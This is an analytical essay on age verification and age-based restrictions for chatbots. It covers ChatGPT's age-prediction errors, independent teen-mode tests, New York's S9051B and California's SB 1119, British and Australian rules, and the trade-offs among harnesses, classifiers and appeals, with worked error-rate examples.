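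None of these OpenAI pages gives an error rate. The best-known figure comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, which, according to The Decoder and Sherwood News, reported in March 2026 that the system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder puts ChatGPT's under-age users at about 100 million a week, so a 12% error rate across all of them would affect about 12 million. The 12% figure came up in a dispute over a planned "adult mode" with erotic content, which OpenAI has since postponed indefinitely. It predates ChatGPT for Teens, and the system may have improved since then.

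There is no published rate for the opposite error, classifying adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version who resent having to provide personal details to leave it, but complaints don't show how common the problem is. Without that rate, the 12% figure, even if accurate, is a poor measure of the system's quality, because OpenAI could cut it to zero by treating everyone as a minor.

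Common Sense Media's testers tried to trigger the switch from several accounts with a registered age of 19. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 messages in more than 160 new chats, mentioning puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission. Eventually they said outright that they were 13. One reply read, "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing" (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). The accounts stayed in the adult version, and ChatGPT never asked for verification.

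This result is hard to reconcile with a policy of choosing the safer experience when in doubt. A handful of accounts can't establish a miss rate, and the testers were presumably adults, so a model that weighs patterns of use over time may have classified their habits as adult. But when a message stated an age, no prediction was necessary. ChatGPT had the same gap that Figueira and colleagues had found months earlier, this time with users logged in and an age-prediction system running.

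### A million users behind a perfect gate

Suppose a service has $N$ users, of whom a share $p$ are minors. It takes a share $\varepsilon$ of minors for adults and a share $\varphi$ of adults for minors. Behind the age check is a gate that never makes a mistake about the age it receives. Then

$$\text{minors admitted}=Np\varepsilon,\qquad \text{adults restricted}=N(1-p)\varphi$$

In an invented example, a service has a million users, 10% of them minors, and its system mistakes 8% of the minors for adults and 5% of the adults for minors. The gate then admits 8,000 minors to the adult version and restricts 45,000 adults to the teenage version. About a third of the people in the teenage version are adults, because adults outnumber minors nine to one.

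The operator can truthfully say that no account with a recorded age under 18 ever reached adult material. A parent is likely to hear this as a promise about children, and that promise is false for 8% of them. The same 8,000 minors are unprotected every day, rather than every child running a small risk on each request, and every rule that depends on age fails for them.

Changing the threshold reduces errors for one group and increases them for the other. If a stricter setting halved the error rate for minors to 4% but raised the error rate for adults to 12%, the gate would admit 4,000 minors and restrict 108,000 adults. It would restrict nearly 16 more adults for each additional minor it stopped.

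Appeals reduce the harm to adults but require them to give up some privacy. If 80% of the 45,000 restricted adults appeal successfully, 36,000 people will have given a company a selfie or their ID, and 9,000 will remain restricted. Minors can appeal too. If a tenth of the 92,000 minors in the teenage version try the selfie check and 5% of those pass, another 460 minors will reach the adult version.

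Under Rule C, the ban on romantic role-play with minors, this 8% error and a classifier that misses 2% of romantic replies would let through 9.8% of forbidden replies, if the errors are independent. Halving the error on minors' ages would reduce this to 5.9%, while halving the classifier's miss rate would reduce it only to 8.9%, so a company in this position would do better to work on the age check than on the classifier.

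### Who should enforce the limit

Educated Guesswork distinguishes determining a user's age from enforcing the age restriction, two tasks that people often conflate when they argue about age limits. Different parties can handle the two tasks.

Most current legal duties fall on the service, and some services have argued for moving them to the device. The device can take over determining the user's age fairly easily, but it often can't take over enforcement, because only the service knows what it is about to show. A phone can refuse to install an app rated for adults, but the same web browser opens both pornography and homework sites, and the same chatbot writes both romance and algebra explanations. Adult websites already use a standard label to mark restricted pages so that the device can hide them. For a chatbot, every reply would need a label, which would require the same classifier that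 Rule C needs.

The objection to relying on services is that they may prefer not to know a user's age. The US law on children's data applies to a general service only if it has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13, and Figueira and colleagues want regulators to make clear that an age stated in a chat counts as actual knowledge. They argue that each provider has a duty to run its own gate until there is a secure device-level standard. Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging among other things that the company collected children's data without taking appropriate steps to find out whether users were children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

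Device-level enforcement is attractive because a single check covers everything on the phone. It becomes difficult when legislators ask the device to judge content. A South Carolina bill would have required a filter that keeps all obscene material off the device, which nobody knows how to build. Lists of forbidden sites block some acceptable material and miss some obscene material, and an operating system has limited control over owner-installed software that tries to evade it. Broad legal definitions also cover volunteers who write free operating systems. MidnightBSD's developers responded to California's law by forbidding use of their system in the state.

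Network filtering is even weaker for this purpose. A filter can block particular sites, but newer encryption increasingly hides even the site's name. At best, a home router could block or allow a chatbot as a whole.

In 2025, while its age prediction was still in development, OpenAI called parental controls the most reliable way for families to guide how ChatGPT is used at home. That may be right for families that set them up. For everyone else, Fowler, writing about the Common Sense tests, wants OpenAI to identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks before giving access. Checking everyone first would catch many of the minors whom prediction misses, but all 900,000 adults in the example above would have to prove their age, instead of only the 45,000 whom the system misjudged.

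The household assistant can avoid most of this argument, because the parent who installs it knows all three ages and can enter them. The policy layer can then enforce the limits without a selfie or an ID. The remaining problem is that the family shares a remote. The safest arrangement is to apply the nine-year-old's limits to anyone who hasn't identified themselves, and to give the 15-year-old and the parent a PIN each.

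## Applying age rules to what a chatbot says and does

Suppose the parent has entered all three ages and everyone uses their own PIN, so the assistant can identify the current user as the 15-year-old. The developer can now make some age restrictions impossible to break, but others will still sometimes fail, depending on what they restrict.

### Features, catalogues and speech

The harness controls voice, memory, notifications, purchases and hours of use. The model can't produce speech unless the harness passes its text to a speech program, and it can't use last week's conversation unless the harness adds that conversation to the input. A teenager therefore can't change either setting by arguing with the model.

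A time limit needs a clock and two counters. If $s$ is the number of minutes in the current session and $d$ the total for the day, a limit of one hour per session and two hours per day is

$$\text{reply}\iff s<60\;\wedge\;d<120$$

All the child's devices have to share the counters, and the system has to use the server's clock so that changing a device's time zone has no effect.

People can rate a catalogue of films, games and recorded stories in advance, but a chatbot writes each reply on request, so it has no catalogue to rate. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) points out that many US state laws apply to a website when a third or more of its content is pornographic, and that nobody can calculate this share for a chatbot.

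| What the rule restricts | Example | Strongest control | What can still go wrong when the age is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature | No purchases, no memory, two hours a day | Harness or policy layer | Another route to the same effect |
| Catalogued content | No film rated above the user's age | Policy layer | A wrong rating, or another route |
| Generated speech | No romance, no flattery | Training, prompt and output classifier | Misses, at some rate |

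Some rules about what a chatbot says look like rules about its features. A company can stop anyone from selecting a "girlfriend" character by deleting it from the menu, but a teenager can still ask the ordinary assistant to play a girlfriend.

Limits on features can still make forbidden replies less frequent. Suppose one reply in a thousand breaks Rule C, the ban on romantic role-play with under-18s, and a teenager sends one message a minute. The teenager would get a forbidden reply about every three days at five hours of use a day, and about every eight days with a two-hour daily limit. Turning off memory may also help, because a simulated relationship is harder to keep up when the chatbot remembers nothing from earlier sessions.

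### New York's twelve prohibited features

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), known by its bill number S9051B, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October. It covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation and adapts to the user, whether or not the company sells it as a companion, so it would probably cover the household assistant. The prohibited features are, in shortened form:

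| Prohibited for minors | Can a fixed check decide it? |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions | No |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | No |
| Presenting personal opinions or making emotional appeals | No |
| Flattery or sycophancy | No |
| Unprompted questions about the user's feelings | No |
| Using personal information from over 12 hours ago or an earlier session | Yes, by withholding old data |
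| Deceiving minors about its mechanical nature | No, though a fixed notice helps |
| Other companionship features named in future regulations | Depends on the regulation |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse | No |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | No |
| Putting engagement ahead of safety | No |
| Sexually explicit material | No |

The rule about old information shows how much a fixed check can do, and what it costs. The harness can attach a time to everything the child tells it. When it combines two pieces of information, for example by summarising a long conversation, the result takes the earlier time:

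$$t(\text{summary})=\min(t_1,t_2)$$

The harness then removes anything too old from the model's input, using an information-flow label that records a time instead of a level of sensitivity. Without the label, a summary written at noon could carry a remark from breakfast into the late evening. The law restricts only information about health, well-being and personal matters, but separating that from the rest would take a classifier. The safest harness therefore discards all old information, including which parts of algebra the 15-year-old finds difficult, so the student has to explain them again every evening.

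S9051B works much like a default-deny policy when a user's age is unknown. A company may provide the listed features only if it doesn't know the user to be a minor and has used an approved method to establish that the user isn't one. A user with no recorded age therefore gets the restricted version. Users' own statements about their age count only if they say they are minors, so a false claim can add restrictions but not remove them.

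No classifier can meet the law's standard for what a chatbot says. A feature is unsafe if it generates a listed output "at any point" in an interaction, and the law contains no exception for a company that made a reasonable effort. If a company's chatbot sends a million messages to children in New York, and 0.1% of them contain flattery that its safeguards missed, it has sent 1,000 forbidden replies. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, so the company could owe $25 million if each reply counted separately. A court might decide that a "design feature" has to be something the company built or encouraged, in which case occasional lapses would not count. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, whom LaCasse interviewed, expects confusion because the law doesn't make clear where ordinary responsiveness becomes prohibited behaviour.

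The law exempts chatbots provided solely for customer service, efficiency improvements, or research or technical assistance, but only if they are "unable to respond" on other topics. A system prompt can't meet a literal reading of that condition, because it only makes off-topic replies unlikely. A chatbot that can only choose among replies people wrote in advance would qualify. Most customer-service chatbots built on language models would qualify only under a looser reading of "unable".

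### California's defaults and reasonable measures

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Most of the law's duties begin on 1 July 2027 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that it covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs across several conversations, which probably includes some general-purpose chatbots.

An operator must either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. In an app, the operator relies mainly on the age bracket that the phone sends. A web browser may not send one, and the state's proposed regulations don't allow operators to rely on a user's own declaration of age. However, the phone's age bracket can itself be based on a declaration, so a birth year typed during the phone's set-up may count even though the same year typed into a website would not.

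For children, the law sets four defaults that only a parent can change:

- The chatbot has no lasting memory of earlier conversations.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A session lasts at most one hour.
- Use of all the operator's companion chatbots totals at most two hours a day.

The harness can enforce all four settings exactly, and a policy layer can check that a request to change them comes from the parent's account. The daily limit is more dependable than the per-session limit because the law does not define when one session ends and another begins. But the daily limit applies to each operator separately, so a child who reaches it can open another company's chatbot.

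For speech, the law requires only "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of output. These include romantic interest in the child, claims to be conscious, disproportionate praise, and encouragement to hide use from parents. A single flattering reply is therefore not a violation if the operator took reasonable measures against flattery. Operators have to assess risks before releasing a chatbot, and independent auditors must later describe the testing that showed whether the safeguards work. The first audits are due by 2029, though companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032.

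California nearly adopted a much stricter standard. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) describes an earlier bill, AB 1064, which would have barred children from any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions. A language model gives almost any text at least a small probability, so a strict court could have found every such chatbot capable of both. Newsom vetoed the bill, writing in a message the Legislature reprinted that he wanted to protect minors without effectively banning them from using the technology.

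California's and New York's laws also differ on chatbot memory. In California, a 16-year-old may reopen yesterday's conversation about exam nerves, provided that the operator doesn't use stored conversations to build a lasting profile. In New York, an operator would probably break the law if its chatbot used what the teenager said yesterday, and the statute has no exception for parental consent. A company that wants one product for both states would have to follow New York's rule.

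### British and Australian rules

Britain's government plans to bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content, according to DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (July 2026). Other chatbots will not be allowed to offer children features that enable sexually explicit content or sexual role-play. MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026) reports that chatbots will also have to make minors take breaks.

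A timer can enforce the breaks. How a company can enforce the role-play rule depends on what "features" means. If it means special modes and characters, the company can comply fully by removing them. If it means that the chatbot must never join in when a child starts a sexual story, the company will need classifiers and will sometimes fail to comply.

DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) explains that Britain's Online Safety Act applies to chatbots that search the internet or let users share content, but not to standalone ones that only write their own replies. The government now has the power to close this gap for illegal content but has not yet made the regulations to do so.

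According to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), the British culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, also told Parliament in September of an ambition to make it "impossible" for children to take, share or view nude images online, and promised a law requiring protections on devices. A phone has to recognise a nude image before it can block one, so this protection also depends on a classifier. Removing the camera would be a fixed rule against taking such pictures, but few parents would buy a phone without a camera.

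Australia's online safety regulator registered industry codes in 2025 that cover AI companion chatbots. Since March 2026, the codes have required age checks to keep children away from sexual and self-harm material.

### What each duty requires

| Duty | What the law requires | Control that could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| New York: no use of old personal information | A result | Harness that discards old data |
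| New York: no flattery, simulated relationships or explicit material | A result | Only replies written in advance; training, prompts and classifiers reduce failures |
| New York's exemption: unable to leave the stated purpose | A design | Replies written in advance |
| California: limits on memory, notifications and hours | A design | Harness and policy layer |
| California: no advertising targeted with personal information from chats | A result | Information-flow labels |
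| California: referral to crisis services | A design | Classifier to notice the crisis, fixed program to show the contact details |
| California: 14 kinds of output | Reasonable effort | Training, prompts and classifiers, with tests |
| Britain, planned: breaks for minors | A design | Timer in the harness |
| Britain, planned: no features enabling sexual role-play | Not yet settled | Removal of modes and characters, perhaps a classifier |

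California's approach to speech matches what the available controls can do. New York's approach gives companies a stronger reason to reduce failures, but also a reason to stop letting children converse with chatbots at all, since that is the only sure way to comply.

### What companies do

In ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI limits what the chatbot says by using content filters and training its models to follow the under-18 rules in its Model Spec. It also offers parental controls over features. At their launch in 2025, these let a linked parent switch off voice, memory and image generation and set Quiet Hours.

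Such settings are strictly enforced only while the accounts are linked, and a teenager can unlink them at any time. California's law largely removes the incentive to unlink, because without a linked parent the strict defaults apply and nobody can change them. A teenager who unlinks from a permissive parent therefore loses the chatbot's memory feature and gets the two-hour limit back.

Character.AI, whose product is conversation with invented characters, made a more drastic change. In late 2025 it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats and offered them more structured formats, such as guided stories. This comes close to withdrawing the product from minors. It prevents romantic role-play in open chat for users the company knows are under 18, but if a model still writes the passages of a guided story, those passages need a classifier.

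With the household assistant, the parent has more options. They could allow the 15-year-old open conversation, with a classifier and a daily limit, and give the nine-year-old a menu of films, timers and recorded stories.

### Tests of teen modes

Few independent tests of teen modes exist. Fowler concluded in an article on the Common Sense Media test that ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe. However, some of the test accounts stayed in the adult version, which shows a fault in detecting age, not in the rules that apply afterwards.

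*Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, from the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes a 2025 test of ChatGPT, before the teen mode existed, using accounts set up for three invented 13-year-olds. According to Commbox's summary, *Fake friend*, researchers worked from a list of 20 prompts and held conversations of up to two hours about mental health, eating disorders and drugs. They then sent prompts on these themes repeatedly through OpenAI's interface for developers, and judged 638 of 1,200 responses (53%) harmful. That interface bypasses the settings of a teenager's account, so the 53% mostly measures the model's training at the time.

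Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI. For most of the risks in those studies, researchers had only proposed a safeguard. They had built few safeguards and evaluated fewer, and the evaluations often measured technical accuracy instead of whether the safeguards reduced harm to children. The review cites a 2025 test on young people's conversations with AI, in which the best moderation system missed about one in three risky exchanges. In another study it cites, companion chatbots responded badly to nearly 80% of simulated teenage crises and referred the user to help in only 10%.

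These figures give California's operators little evidence about which measures are reasonable. A more useful test would run the same scripted conversations on adult accounts and on teenage accounts with a confirmed age, then report misses and false blocks for each rule. The difference in results between the accounts would show what the teen mode contributes.

### "Cannot be bypassed by the user"

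Hypereum, a British company with one founder and one product in development, told the government's consultation that most child safety measures are applied in the wrong place. It argues that a determined teenager can get past a content filter in minutes, and that checking ages doesn't change what the chatbot does afterwards. The company recommends enforcing policy in the system's architecture, which it says "cannot be bypassed by the user". Its example is a ban on sexual content in conversations with under-18s that doesn't rely on a classifier, which might miss some of that content.

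The claim is sound for features and catalogued content. If every purchase goes through a policy layer, the 15-year-old can't get a forbidden one approved by arguing. Hypereum also calls for a chatbot to stop completely when its safety controls are unavailable, which is default-deny applied to conversation. Too many products keep running instead, and a child can't tell that the controls are down.

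The claim fails for the company's own example, because the policy engine would need a classifier to identify sexual replies and would miss any that the classifier missed. If the classifier performed like the best moderation system in the test that Saha and colleagues cite, about a third of risky exchanges would get through even if nobody bypassed the check.

Hypereum calls filters and age checks necessary but not sufficient, and it lists a content filter among the safety controls whose failure should halt the system. It also says that the architecture doesn't depend on the user's age, but a rule for under-18s can't work without that information.

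The company's third proposal is a log that reveals tampering. Each record $r_i$ gets a code computed from the record and from the previous code:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},r_i)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, which produces a different code if anything in its input changes. Altering an old record therefore breaks every later link. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the codes, so an outside party should hold a recent one. The log would help a parent or court establish what the chatbot told a child, but it can't prevent the chatbot from saying it.

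### Blocking help along with harm

The most serious drawback of rules about speech is that they may block information children need. A filter for sexual content can block a question about contraception, and a filter for self-harm can block a teenager's question about how to help a friend.

An average error rate can hide how often a filter wrongly blocks children's requests for help. Suppose children send 100,000 messages, of which 500 ask for health advice or support, and the filter wrongly blocks 50 of those 500. That is one in ten requests for help, but it adds only 0.05 percentage points to the overall false-block rate, so an operator has to measure errors on such requests separately.

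SB 1119 states that its limits on speech don't prohibit age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying or other unsafe circumstances. This protects an operator who provides such information, but a classifier may still wrongly block it. Whenever the classifier blocks a reply on a sensitive subject, a fixed program in the harness can show a page of advice and helplines that people wrote beforehand. The page should also remain available after the child reaches the two-hour limit.

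New York's list may also cover harmless requests. A nine-year-old who wants to talk to a friendly dragon is asking the chatbot to play a character that is alive, and an opinion on which draft of an essay is better may count as a personal opinion. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft of the bill would cover homework tutors and reading aids. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, warned that vague definitions would discourage companies from offering useful AI to young people.

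Supporters reasonably reply that harm can come from the relationship itself, not only from explicit content. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) presents the bill as a ban on features that simulate companionship. But the statute defines those features by individual outputs, so it also covers the dragon. The attorney general can make rules under the act, and one that distinguished a short game from an ongoing relationship would solve much of the problem.

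### Teenagers who go elsewhere

Strict rules may also send teenagers to services with no rules. Tech Policy Press reports that after some US states required age checks for pornography, some users hid their location and others moved to sites that ignored the law. In Britain, visits to non-compliant sites rose sharply in the month after similar checks began. Teenagers could also turn to chatbot models that run on their own computers, where no company can apply a filter.

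Whether a restriction still helps depends on how many leave and how bad the alternative is. Let $r$ be the rate of harmful replies on the original service, $s$ the rate after the restriction, and $u$ the rate on the unrestricted alternative. If a share $d$ of teenagers leave, and they chat as much as before, the restriction reduces harmful replies overall when

$$(1-d)s+du<r\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d<\frac{r-s}{u-s}$$

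With invented rates of 10, 2 and 40 per thousand messages, the restriction helps if fewer than about 21% of users leave. Nobody has published these rates for a teen mode. The evidence from pornography sites shows that some people leave, but not what share would leave a chatbot they mostly use for homework.

Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) shows how many children the choice affects. In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, OpenAI argues for access with safeguards, a position that also suits its business. The argument is stronger against removing chat altogether than against turning off notifications or purchases, since few teenagers would change services if they lost either feature.

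### Adults' speech and privacy

New York's law also restricts adults until they prove their age. Adults must pass an age check if they want a flattering companion or want the assistant to remember a medical condition from last week. The law softens this by requiring a choice of methods, at least one of which must either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the operator. Operators must immediately delete the information they collect for the check, unless another law requires them to keep it.

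In June 2025 the US Supreme Court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornographic websites. That ruling does not settle whether a state may require them before a chatbot offers an opinion or plays a character, which is a much broader category of speech. Limiting age checks to sexual content and long-term companionship would reduce the burden on adults, but the operator would then need a classifier to detect when a conversation involved either one.

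### Rigid age bands

New York's prohibitions apply equally to a nine-year-old and a 17-year-old. CCIA wanted the law to cover only children under 13, to avoid restricting teenagers' access to information. That would leave 15-year-olds with no protection from romantic role-play, which seems too much to give up for easier access to information.

Graded rules are a better answer. *Age Matters* (Nirmani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,429 app reviews that discussed age and found complaints about unsuitable content for children as well as about strict or faulty age checks. It recommends flexible or gradual restrictions. Reviews can't show how common either problem is, because satisfied users often don't write them. Britain plans a similarly flexible rule for social media, an overnight curfew that will be on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds but that they can switch off themselves.

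A policy layer can enforce gradual limits on features as easily as a single cut-off, for instance by adding 15 minutes to the daily time limit on each birthday. Adjusting what the chatbot says by age is harder, because the developer has to set and test a separate threshold for each age group. Gradual limits also require a more exact age than the brackets a phone sends, so a service open to the public would have to collect more information about each child, while in a household the parent has already entered the child's exact age.
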